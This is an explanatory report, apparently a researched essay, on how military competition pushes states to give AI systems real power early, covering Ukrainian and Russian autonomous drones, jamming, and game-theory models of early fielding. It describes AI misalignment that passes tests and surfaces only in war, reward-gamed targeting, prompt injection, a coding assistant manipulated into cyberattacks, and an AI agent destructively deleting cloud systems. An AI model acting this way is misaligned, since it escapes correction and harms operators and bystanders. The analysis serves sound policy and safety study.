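# Why Military Competition Pushes States to Give AI Systems Real Power Early, and What That Does to the Risk of Losing Control

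## What does it mean to give an AI system military power?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to interpret data, recommend actions or control machines. Its uses range from summarizing intelligence reports to steering drones, and much of it is past the research stage. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 systems from nine countries, 14 of them in service by 2024.

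Concrete power is the ability of an AI system to cause physical or military effects, such as a strike or a network intrusion, directly or through people who routinely follow its recommendations. Public argument tends to focus on whether a system is "autonomous" and whether a machine may kill without a person's consent, but concrete power is more useful to ask about because it also covers systems that only give advice. A program that only recommends targets can shape a war more than a missile that picks its own, if officers routinely follow the program's recommendations. Armed forces hand over concrete power by delegation, which means passing to a system a decision that a person used to make. This can happen by formal order or through habit.

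### A ladder of delegated power

At the lowest level of military power, an AI system summarises intelligence. Defense Llama, a language model that the company Scale AI adapted for defence work, can condense reports for a commander. The software determines what the summary leaves out, and the commander still decides everything else.

At the next level up are decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend targets or plans but do not themselves fire. The American Project Maven and the Israeli system Lavender, both in service, are examples. Simmons-Edler and colleagues nonetheless want regulators to treat such software much like a weapon, because advice can shape a lethal decision as surely as a guidance system can.

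The next step is guiding a weapon after a person has launched it. The American Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then crashes into its target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that an operator controlled earlier versions until the final dive, though the guidance system could pursue the chosen target if the radio link failed. Ukraine went somewhat further in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia. Operators picked the final targets, but the drones could correct their own flight after losing the signal and identify and rank targets with onboard cameras.

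At the level above guidance, a person decides where and when to send the weapon, and the weapon selects its targets within that area. The Israeli Harpy has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters unaided since the early 1990s, but it follows a simple rule and behaves predictably. Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, reportedly relies on AI to recognise, select and attack targets without an operator. It can be hard to establish whether a given weapon chooses its own targets. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya, without a data link to any operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

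Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast 80,000 Hours how a coordinated swarm differs from ten thousand drones that each look for a target. Drones in a swarm divide the targets among themselves, attack from several sides at once and repair their own communications. Armies have squads, companies and battalions largely because no human commander can give direct orders to ten thousand soldiers. Software might be able to direct that many drones, and would then be making allocation decisions that no person could follow one by one. Hivemind, a system from the American company Shield AI that includes swarm coordination, is already in service.

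At the highest level, software directs a force by assigning missions, moving units and setting priorities among them. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), defence contractors have built command software that does part of this. It automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes "kill chains", the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. The American plan for joint command and control has three pillars, "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is mainly in the second, where it is meant to speed up a commander's decisions. Scale AI promotes a more ambitious idea, "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would plan, test and carry out multi-step actions. Scharre expects people in such a war to resemble a coach on the sidelines, who can change the general guidance but not intervene in the play.

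### Access to computer networks

An AI system can have military power without controlling a weapon. If it has access to computer networks, it can copy secrets, shut down services or damage machinery from any rung of the ladder. Stuxnet, malicious software with no known AI in it, wrecked uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant by taking over the system that ran them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) discusses Stuxnet alongside newer cases that do involve AI. In one, an allegedly state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code, a commercial coding assistant, into helping throughout a series of cyberattacks. In another, in December 2025, an AI agent at Amazon mistakenly deleted and rebuilt part of the company's cloud system, causing an outage of more than 13 hours.

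Network access should be considered alongside the ladder because it increases whatever other power a system has. A program whose official task is to summarise reports has little power if it can only read them. If it can also write to the network that carries orders, it could alter those orders or the logs its supervisors use to check on it. Official rules also tend to treat network access separately. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to cyberspace capabilities.

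### Measuring how much power a system holds

The ladder sorts systems by task, which is only a rough guide to their power. A program that nominates targets for a whole campaign may contribute to far more deaths than a munition that finds and attacks radars within a few square kilometres. Three measures give a better estimate.

The most obvious part of an AI system's military power is what it can do: how many weapons it can use, over what area, and against which kinds of target. A system can be physically capable of far more than its operators let it do. Chin and colleagues compare this to a heating system that could warm a house in a blizzard but that someone has set never to run at full power. Such a setting limits power only while it stays in place.

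How much power an AI system has also depends on how much time a person has to intervene. American warships have an automatic mode for shooting down incoming missiles, which the crew can switch on when threats arrive too fast for human reactions. A crew member may still have a button that stops the system, but it helps only if there is enough time to notice a mistake, understand it and press the button. This is a real concern even with narrow, well-understood machines, as Patriot air-defence batteries were involved in several friendly-fire incidents in 2003.

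The last measure, and the one people most often overlook, is how hard it is to withdraw the system. Chin and colleagues describe owners who want to change what an AI system does but put it off because replacing the system would cost too much, or who cannot reach it because it is running far away by itself. They also describe Klarna, a payments company that let an AI assistant take over much of its customer service, saw quality fall and had to start hiring people again. Klarna had time to do this, but an army that has stopped training drone pilots cannot hire new ones in the middle of an offensive while its enemy keeps fighting.

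### The human's place in the loop

The usual terms for human involvement mostly describe the second of these measures, time. A person is in the loop if the system needs their approval for each action, and on the loop if they watch the system and can stop it. People are out of the loop when no one can intervene in time.

These terms match official categories only roughly. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, which is close to "in the loop". It calls a weapon autonomous if, "once activated", it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". That definition includes weapons under an operator's supervision, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) shows, so it covers both "on" and "out of"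 the loop. US rules also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the government describes "appropriate" as a flexible term. President Trump ordered a revision of these rules by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Other governments word the standard differently. In a joint statement of September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site.

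Even a clear definition can be hard to apply in the field. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. A person selected the target group, so a human was in the loop at launch, but it is much less clear whether that approval still covers a lone tank under the trees two kilometres away.

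### One drone in three settings

Anduril's Altius drone shows that hardware and software do little to determine how much power an AI system has. Linked to the company's Lattice software, the drone can recognise and track targets and hunt together with other drones, and it can fly a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as a drone with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that, in practice, an operator has to make the final decision on each attack. The table adds a third, hypothetical setting, in which a commander sends the drone into an area where jamming cuts the radio link. All the times and costs in the table are illustrative.

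| Setting | What the software may do | Time for a person to intervene | Cost of withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in the loop | Find and track a target, then propose an attack | As long as the target stays in view | Low: the operator searches the video by eye, more slowly |
| Operator on the loop | Attack unless someone stops it | Seconds between the drone's choice and the impact | Moderate: each operator covers fewer drones, so the unit needs more people |
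| No link to an operator | Attack whatever matches the target description | None after launch | High, if the unit has no other weapon that works under jamming |

The drone could run identical code in all three rows. The rows differ in what the drone is permitted to do, the circumstances, and how much the unit has come to rely on it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission, so delegated power can increase greatly without a new weapon or any change that an outsider could see.

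### Unreliability, capture and misalignment

Suppose that a drone destroys a vehicle belonging to its own side. The event could have three quite different causes.

The system may be unreliable. AI models are often brittle: their performance drops sharply when conditions differ from those of their training, even in ways a person would think irrelevant. A model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. Alternatively, an enemy may have taken control of the system by corrupting its training data or by planting instructions in the material it reads (prompt injection). The Pentagon's 2012 directive listed malfunctions, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks together as causes of failure, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. Grouping them is sensible for many purposes, because the damage looks the same whatever the cause.

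The remaining possibility is misalignment, which means the system is pursuing a goal other than the one its operators intended, rather than merely making errors. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery driver whose bonus depends on scanning each parcel at the right address. The driver scans every parcel but keeps them all, and still scores perfectly on the company's measure. A military counterpart would be a targeting system that was rewarded in training for confirmed kills, and therefore favours strikes its commanders would have refused had they understood the choice.

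The causes call for different remedies. Testing in more kinds of terrain exposes unreliability, and better security makes capture harder. Misalignment is hard to detect by testing because a misaligned system may be very competent. It can pass every test in which its aim and its operators' aim lead to the same action, and act against its operators' aim only in situations that nobody tested, which for a weapon may be those of an actual war.

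### What it is to lose control

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing the surroundings, deciding what to do, and intervening. People also need enough capacity to deal with disruptions to their plans, the ability to change their goals, and subordinates or machines whose aims fit with their own. If any of these fails, people lose some control, whether or not an AI system has gained any. Much writing on loss of control uses the term more narrowly, to mean that a highly capable AI system escapes human oversight.

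On this account, people invite AI into military decision-making, so it does not have to seize power. In 2025 a US major general disclosed that he consulted ChatGPT on leadership decisions affecting thousands of soldiers, to help him decide at the right time. Chin and colleagues observe that the case for doing so often sounds compelling because the other side might be doing the same. They also distinguish AI from earlier military technology, which expanded what people could do, whereas AI has begun to affect the choice of what to do.

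Their concept is so broad that it would cover missing a train. For military AI a narrower definition is more useful: loss of control is a state of affairs in which people can no longer correct, stop or withdraw an AI system without consequences they could not bear. An unreliable system that an army dares not switch off would meet this definition, even if the system were neither malicious nor misaligned. The narrower definition keeps two points from the broader account. The first is that control depends on who holds it and at what level, so a platoon may lose control of a drone while the army can still ground the fleet. The second is that people can recover from some losses of control but not others. Chin and colleagues imagine a government whose AI border monitoring makes too many errors. The government sends a battle-ready force to replace the system during repairs, and the neighbouring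 state takes the force for a threat, so a technical fault that engineers could have fixed becomes an armed confrontation.

### The argument in three steps

A military rival can raise the cost referred to in the phrase "at a cost they could bear." The argument that competition makes loss of control more likely starts from this point.

1. Competition and volatility make early fielding attractive. Early fielding means putting a system into military use before its reliability and aims have been tested to the standard its power calls for. An environment is volatile if war may come soon, or the balance of power may shift quickly, and rivals cannot see each other's progress well.
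2. Early fielding places concrete power in systems that people understand poorly, so that unreliability, openings for capture and misalignment go unnoticed until the systems are in use.
3. The same competition makes that power hard to take back, since a state that withdraws a faulty system may fall behind a rival that keeps its own running, a link between competition and shutdown that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also drawn.

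Each step in this argument can be wrong even if the others are right. Armed forces in an intense rivalry might still hold back if untested systems lose battles. States might field systems early but limit them to the lower levels of power, or test them thoroughly enough in use that few surprises remain. A poorly understood system with real power might still be easy to withdraw if its owners kept trained people and older equipment ready to take over.

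## Why does combat reward leaving decisions to machines?

Some of the pressure to field AI early comes from rivalry between governments, but much of it comes from people in combat, for whom delegating to machines solves practical problems such as shooting down a missile or getting a drone past a jammer. How much they need to delegate depends on the problem. Having only seconds to respond may justify letting a machine fire, while a jammed radio link may only justify letting it steer.

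### Too few seconds

Suppose a missile flies towards a ship at 1 km per second and the ship's radar picks it up at 25 km. The missile will hit in 25 seconds. The crew must fire at least 5 seconds before impact, which leaves 20 seconds for deciding. If a person needs 10 seconds to check each missile and approve a shot, one operator can deal with two missiles, and a third arriving at the same time will get through.

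More generally, the number of missiles that one operator can handle is

n = (d/v − r) / t, rounded down,

where d is the distance at which the radar detects the missiles, v is their speed, r is how long before impact the crew must fire, and t is the time a person needs for each decision. A second operator raises the total from two to four, so a navy could in principle meet larger salvos by training more people. It cannot meet faster missiles that way. At 2 km per second the missile arrives in 12.5 seconds, and the crew has 7.5 seconds for a decision that takes 10. Extra operators are useless here because none of them can finish even one decision. The ship needs a radar that sees further, or a machine that can fire without waiting for approval.

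Navies and air defence forces long ago began leaving some firing decisions to machines. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot batteries can all, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person firing each shot. A crew that switches on the automatic mode is deciding in advance to engage anything that meets the system's criteria until someone switches the mode off.

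Automatic defence is easier to accept at sea than elsewhere. CNA's *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting* rates the risk of collateral damage as relatively low when a ship defends itself against missiles and torpedoes. The Patriot's friendly-fire incidents of 2003 happened over land, in airspace shared with allied aircraft. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that countries have had automatic defences since at least the 1980s but have not used the automatic modes widely in conflicts, so there is much less combat experience with them than their age suggests.

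Attacks on computer networks can leave defenders even less time. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a self-copying program that used no AI, reached most of the vulnerable computers on the internet in about ten minutes. A security team that had to approve every countermeasure would have been too slow, which is why network defenders let software block suspicious traffic by itself. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a study of Chinese military thinking about AI, cites a Chinese defence industry expert who considers "information agility" critical to winning in air, electromagnetic and cyber operations. Attackers usually have more time, because an intruder may spend months inside a network before doing any damage, and people can decide what to hit during that period.

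### More drones than people can fly

Ukrainian units flew more than 304,000 drone missions in November 2025, about 10,000 a day, and destroyed or damaged 81,500 targets with drones. The figures come from Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, in Ukrainska Pravda's *Around 60% of frontline strikes carried out by drones* (2025).

Hitting one target with one small drone takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). There is a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer preparing the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. If crews of that size flew every mission, and each crew flew five a day, Ukraine would need 6,000 to 12,000 people on duty daily. Twice as many drones would need twice as many people, unless software took over some of the jobs.

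Ukraine cannot easily find more drone pilots. Russia has roughly three times its manpower by the usual estimate, according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, and Ukrainian developers hope that software will free pilots to do more. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded the drone guidance company The Fourth Law, wants full autonomy to multiply Ukraine's small attack drones "by a factor of 100", but he concedes that it is feasible only in one-off demonstrations so far. Richer armies also have a reason to send fewer people into combat, because rescuing them can take a large force. After the United States lost an F-15E over Iran in April 2026, it used 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel to bring back the crew of two.

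Large numbers of drones also have to be coordinated, and Ukraine uses around 400 types. Its battlefield software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now keeps friendly drones out of each other's way, helps to tell friend from foe and analyses live video with AI. People still decide on the attacks, but CSIS judges that the Ukrainian drone force would be unmanageable without such software. Delta already has considerable power, if power is measured by how hard a system is to withdraw. Russia is building an equivalent, Svod.

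Large numbers of attackers do not always overwhelm human defenders, however. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shahed-type drones, long-range weapons that fly into their targets. In some of the largest or deepest raids, only about 5% of the drones hit anything, while on days with 100 to 200 drones the share could reach 40% to 50%, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. If numbers alone overwhelmed the defenders, a larger share of drones would hit in the larger raids. Most Shaheds are slow, so many separate crews get a chance to stop each one, an advantage the ship in the example does not have.

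Ukraine still has reasons to automate part of this defence too. Newer Shaheds are faster and can manoeuvre to avoid interceptors, and a delay in the video link makes them harder for a pilot to follow. Ukraine began using piloted interceptor drones against Shaheds in August 2025. From November it made dozens of interceptions in which AI steered the final approach, according to a New York Times report that JL (2026) reproduces in part. That is few compared with the roughly 5,300 Shahed-type drones that CSIS counts for October 2025 alone.

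### How jamming led to drones that steer themselves

Most drones on the Ukrainian front need a continuous radio link so that a pilot can watch through the drone's camera and steer. A jammer breaks the link by filling the frequency with noise, and the drone crashes or drifts off course. Pavlov and Hunder reported for Reuters that jammers were everywhere along the front by November 2025.

The usual remedy is "last-mile targeting". While the video link still works, the pilot clicks on a vehicle, a bunker or a soldier on the screen. The drone tracks that object and flies at it even if the link then fails. The Kyiv Independent compares the basic technique to the focus tracking in a good digital camera. Simple versions follow a patch of pixels and can lose a vehicle that drives into shadow, while better ones recognise the vehicle itself. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that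 when he places a marker from two or three kilometres away, the software adjusts it to the car. The pilot still chooses the target, but the software now helps determine which object he meant.

Other software replaces satellite navigation, which jammers also disrupt. The drone finds its position by comparing the roads, rivers and contours below it with stored satellite images, as Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) explains. American Tomahawk cruise missiles used a similar method in the 1980s. The price and scale are new, with estimates for The Fourth Law's guidance modules ranging from about $70 to $300 per drone.

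Both sides adapt within months. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, flew small attack drones for Ukraine for six months from late 2024 and came away disillusioned, partly because they were so easy to jam. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that Ukraine began using AI targeting on a large scale on short-range drones in 2025 and on mid-range drones in 2026, and that it has attacked Russian supply convoys relentlessly since that spring. Russia began training its V2U drone to dodge Ukrainian anti-aircraft drones, according to the Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). If an army spent a year testing each new version, the enemy would often have changed the conditions before the tests were finished.

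But militaries can also get around jamming without AI. Many Russian and Ukrainian drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect and which keeps the pilot in full control. In January 2026 Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian supply lines after fitting large numbers of drones with Starlink satellite terminals, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. The terminals extended pilots' reach without handing any decisions to software.

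### How much the guidance helps

Three sets of figures compare piloted drones with AI-guided ones. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official gave Reuters hit rates for piloted drones and a forecast for AI-guided ones, and The Christian Science Monitor published both. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites figures from a March 2025 CSIS report. Azhnyuk gave the Kyiv Independent preliminary results from one brigade that uses his company's products.

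| Source | Piloted drones | AI-guided drones | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Christian Science Monitor | 30–50%, but as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | Official's estimate; the AI figure is a prediction |
| Steckler | 10–20% | 70–80% | Share of drones that reach the target |
| Kyiv Independent | 20% | 80% | Manufacturer's claim |

Reported hit rates with AI guidance agree fairly well, but those without it vary, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A crew that already hits half its targets would hit 1.6 times as many, and a novice who hits one in ten would hit eight times as many. If that is roughly right, guidance software helps most when an army is short of experienced pilots. None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison, and reaching a target does not always mean destroying it. Steckler adds that the precision of AI-assisted strikes remains low.

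Estimates of how many drones have the software should also be treated with caution. In March, Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate by Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, that Ukraine wanted to raise the AI-guided share of its drone purchases that year from 0.5% to at least 50%, or about a million drones. By late November, Reuters counted dozens of such systems, some installed in thousands of drones, which suggests a much smaller total. Bondar herself suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

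Use had become much heavier by the summer of 2026. In three months, Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets, American-made attack drones with a range of over 200 km, and most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that a defence source confirmed both points to Janes. This is better evidence than a company's brochure, but it comes from one unnamed person.

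### Who selects the target?

Ukraine's stated rule is that a human, not an AI system, must make any decision to strike. Last-mile targeting fits the rule, because the pilot picks the object before the software takes over. It is less clear whether the Hornet does. Janes's reference entry describes a system for the "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets", and Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026) describes Hornets autonomously hunting for supply trucks as far as 100 miles from the front. Neither account establishes whether a person approves each strike.

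Ukrainian drones reportedly broke the rule early on. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone maker Aero Center, told reporters about a 2024 test in which ten quadcopters flew in a "Terminator" mode with no live video link or human control in the final phase. Later reconnaissance found a couple of dead Russian soldiers and a wrecked truck, according to Particle.news' *Ukrainian Maker Says Fully Autonomous Drones Killed Soldiers in 2024 Test*. The account comes from the manufacturer and, even if accurate, describes one experiment rather than a regular practice.

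The evidence that software selects targets is stronger for Russia. Bondar (2026) judges that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone in combat, the V2U. Ukrainian technicians who examined captured V2Us found no communication parts that an operator could have used, and enough onboard computing power to run AI software for perception and decisions. But in an earlier description, from June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, which would let a pilot fly the drone over the mobile phone network (*The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*). Russia may have built several versions. It is also unclear what its engineers trained the drone to attack, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*.

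On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) says that investigators who examined the wreckage of this and other Molniyas found cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The Insider adds that operators had sent the drone to that gas station, and that software selected the final target during the last stretch of the flight. The software's developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks.

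The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody could have called the drone off at the end. They are weaker evidence of how the software selected its target, and the investigators worked for one side in the war. Even by their account, people chose the place and the software chose only the object within it. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, though Bondar had already linked the V2U to civilian casualties in April.

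Experts disagree about whether to call these systems autonomous. A CSIS article says no country has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that receives a goal and works out everything else for itself, but it also calls the V2U fully autonomous. Steckler wrote in August 2026 that all unmanned systems still need at least one human pilot, which seems to conflict with the Ukrainian findings. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since a drone can fall well short of the CSIS standard and still count as autonomous under the Pentagon's looser definition.

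### The battlefield singularity

If machines keep getting faster, much more of war might come to resemble the missile example. Some Chinese military writers call the end point a battlefield "singularity", at which AI has sped up decisions and operations so much that human commanders can no longer keep up with the fighting or take part in each choice. Commanders would keep ultimate authority and supervise the machines from "on the loop", while the machines would do most of the fighting. Kania cites a March 2016 article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College for this idea.

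The timing was tied to a match that same month, in which the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) held high-level seminars on what the result meant for command. Go is an odd guide to the value of speed in war, since the players take turns and neither gains much by moving first.

Scharre, who wrote the preface to Kania's study, gave the best-known English account of the idea. Machines already act too fast for people in narrow areas such as automatic ship defence, and he imagines this spreading over several decades to a whole front, with thousands of drones on each side. It would spread because the time a commander has to decide depends partly on how fast the enemy acts. A commander who needs ten seconds is safe against an opponent who needs twenty but in trouble against one who needs two. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary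 of defence, has asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are worse but faster. Scharre sees no obvious way to limit the speed of war, and fears that the race could end in a "flash war" that escalates before people can stop it.

So far, little in Ukraine resembles this race. Drones there steer themselves mainly because of jamming, and crews of three to six still choose most targets at a human pace. Interceptors that chase manoeuvring Shaheds come closer to it. Small drones also lack the computing power for fast judgement. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that can run on portable hardware perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions, and that models that can reason take far longer than a battle allows. Better chips may remove this obstacle, but for now people often make the more complicated decisions faster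 and better than machines do.

The PLA has not adopted the singularity as doctrine either. Kania found no consensus on it in 2017 and thought that Chinese command culture could encourage or discourage handing decisions to machines. Senior officers distrust their subordinates and like to direct small units themselves, so they might welcome software that lets them bypass the ranks in between, or they might refuse to give software authority that they would not give a subordinate. The official line is cautious. The PLA's newspaper argued at the end of 2024 that AI must remain a tool under human judgement, according to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025). In June 2026 it warned that AI models' tendency to give users the answers they want posed a "severe threat" to command, the South China Morning Post reported. These articles show what the PLA wants its officers to believe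 in peacetime, but it might act differently if it were losing a war.

### Decisions that can wait

Most military decisions allow more time than shooting down a missile does. A staff planning an attack on a bridge has hours or weeks, because the bridge will not move. Commanders can also choose to act faster than they have to, as the United States did when it used AI to speed up its targeting in Iran in 2026. Scharre adds that an officer can follow an order too vague to program, such as "defend yourself, but don't start a war", and that this ability may matter more in a crisis than a quick reaction. The Belfer Center expects American leaders to reason this way if China blockades Taiwan. They would probably limit autonomous weapons to tasks such as gathering intelligence or laying advanced smart mines because of the risk of escalation.

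Jamming gives armies only a limited reason to delegate decisions to drones, because it usually cuts the link near the end of the flight, and a person can choose the target before then. Ukraine does this even for attacks deep inside Russia, where drones fly far beyond radio range. According to the Kyiv Independent, there is no chance that Ukraine will soon let those drones select their own targets, because they spend so long over cities full of civilians. According to Bondar, current software can tell a tank from a person but cannot reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. An army that let such a drone choose targets freely near the front would risk its own troops, so commanders have a military reason not to delegate that choice.

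Moving targets are the difficult case, because a pilot can choose a fuel depot before launch but not a particular truck that will be somewhere on a road 100 miles away in an hour. If jammers block the link by then, the army has to find a better link (as Russia did with Starlink terminals), give up the truck, or let the drone select one. Letting the drone select is cheaper, and a wrong choice is easier to tolerate on a military supply road than at a gas station in a city.

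## When does rivalry make it rational to field an AI system too early?

An army that is already fighting knows it will use whatever it fields, while a government at peace has to guess whether war will come before its new system has been properly tested, and what its rival will do in the meantime. Under that uncertainty, fielding the system early can be a reasonable gamble even for a government that understands the risks, but it can also leave both rivals worse off than if neither had gambled.

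### A model with two states

Suppose two rival states have each built an AI system that directs drones, and both systems need more testing. Each state can wait until testing ends or field its system now, and must choose without knowing what the other will do. The example is invented and its numbers are on an arbitrary scale, but it helps to separate the quantities that matter:

- p is the chance of war before the systems are trustworthy.
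- G is what a state gains in that war if it alone has fielded its system, so its expected gain is pG.
- D is what a state loses in that war if only its rival has fielded, so its expected loss is pD.
- r is the expected loss to each state from each system fielded early. The rival bears this loss too, because a system that misreads a radar signal could start a war that neither side wanted.

A state that fields a system early while its rival waits expects pG − r, and the rival expects −pD − r. If both field systems early, neither has an advantage, and each expects −2r because two untested systems can go wrong. If both wait, each gets 0.

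Let G be 40, D be 100 and r be 5. If p is 10%, then pG is 4 and pD is 10, which gives these payoffs (State A's first, then State B's):

| | B waits | B fields |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −15, −1 |
| A fields | −1, −15 | −10, −10 |

If B waits, A does better to wait (0) than to field its system (−1). If B fields, A does better to field (−10) than to wait (−15). Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Both states do best when both wait, but each will field if it expects the other to.

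Both sides will wait only if they trust each other quite strongly. A loses only 1 point by fielding when B waits, but 5 by waiting when B fields. A should therefore field if it sees more than a one-in-six chance that B will. A government that is 80% sure its rival will wait still has reason to field.

If the chance of war rises to 20%, trust no longer helps. Fielding alone now brings 8 − 5 = 3, better than the 0 each state gets if both wait. Waiting while the rival fields brings −25, worse than the −10 from fielding as well. Each state does best by fielding whatever the other does, so both field and get −10, though both would have preferred to wait and get 0, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post that disputes the comparison, people who defend building advanced AI by saying that someone else will build it anyway are assuming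 this kind of game.

At a 4% chance of war, pG is 1.6 and pD is 4. A state that fields alone gets −3.4. If its rival fields, a state gets −10 by fielding too and −9 by waiting. Both states therefore wait, whatever each expects the other to do.

Fielding is the best choice whatever the rival does if r is below pG, and waiting is the best choice whatever the rival does if r is above pD. If r is between pG and pD, each state should do what it expects the other to do. With these values of G, D and r, waiting is best when the chance of war is below 5%, and fielding is best when it is above 12.5%.

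The longer testing takes, the more likely war is to start before a system is trustworthy. If war has a 5% chance of starting each year, a state would wait for any test programme shorter than a year, but would field the system at once if testing took more than about 2.6 years. A system that takes longer to test is therefore more tempting to field untested, unless its r is also higher, as it may well be.

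### The security dilemma

Neither state in the 10% case wants to attack. State A may field its drones only because it fears that B will field its own, but B sees the new drones without seeing why A fielded them. This is a security dilemma, in which a step that one state takes for its own safety makes its rival less safe and provokes a matching step.

AI makes the dilemma harder to escape because it is difficult to observe. Satellite images can show how many bombers a rival has, but not whether a drone's software waits for an operator's approval. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that even the owners of AI systems measure their capabilities imprecisely and often get them wrong. If a state cannot distinguish a rival's restraint from secret progress, it will have trouble getting its estimate of the chance that the rival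 fields a system early below one in six.

Shared risk, by contrast, encourages states to wait. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a game model of the race to include dangers such as misalignment and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. Here too, if r rises from 5 to 11 while the chance of war stays at 10%, both states wait even without any trust between them, provided that both know how high r is.

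### Where the model could mislead

The model holds r fixed, but war may raise it. In a war, a system faces jamming, deception and untested conditions, and its operators have less time to correct it. Suppose that each state loses 2 points from fielding an untested system in peacetime and another 30 if war comes. At a 10% chance of war, r is still 5. But the chance of war must now exceed 20%, instead of 12.5%, before fielding is best whatever the rival does. If the wartime loss were above 40, the value of G, fielding first would never be worthwhile, however likely war became. Waiting is now the safe choice only if the chance of war is below about 3%, because a state loses little by fielding a system as a precaution if it causes little trouble in peacetime.

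Fielding a system may also make war more likely. Suppose that each side loses 200 points in a war, whoever wins, and that fielding one system raises the chance of war from 20% to 22%. The added risk lowers each side's expected payoff by 4 points. A state that fields while its rival waits now gets 8.8 − 5 − 4 = −0.2, so the prisoner's dilemma turns back into a trust dilemma. A rise of two percentage points is enough to change the game, and no government can estimate the chance of war that precisely.

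States may also misjudge r. If the true value is 5 but a government believes it is 3, it will field the system at a 10% chance of war, expecting to gain 1 point but losing 1 instead. There are reasons to expect errors that favor early fielding. Misalignment may not show up in tests. If several states each make an estimate, the most optimistic one fields first, and the others then have to respond. Rendall and colleagues call a version of this problem the "unilateralist's curse". Governments can also overestimate the threat from a rival, and companies that sell AI have an interest in encouraging this.

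Finally, rivals rarely have equal stakes. Suppose State B has more to gain from fielding alone, so that its G is 60 rather than 40. At a 10% chance of war, its expected gain is 6, which is more than r, so it fields whatever A does. A would have preferred to wait, but now it fields too, so one state's stronger motive is enough to make both field. If B's G is still 40 and its possible loss D is only 40, perhaps because it has good defences, B will wait whatever A does. A can then wait too, if it knows this.

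### Models of a race to build AI

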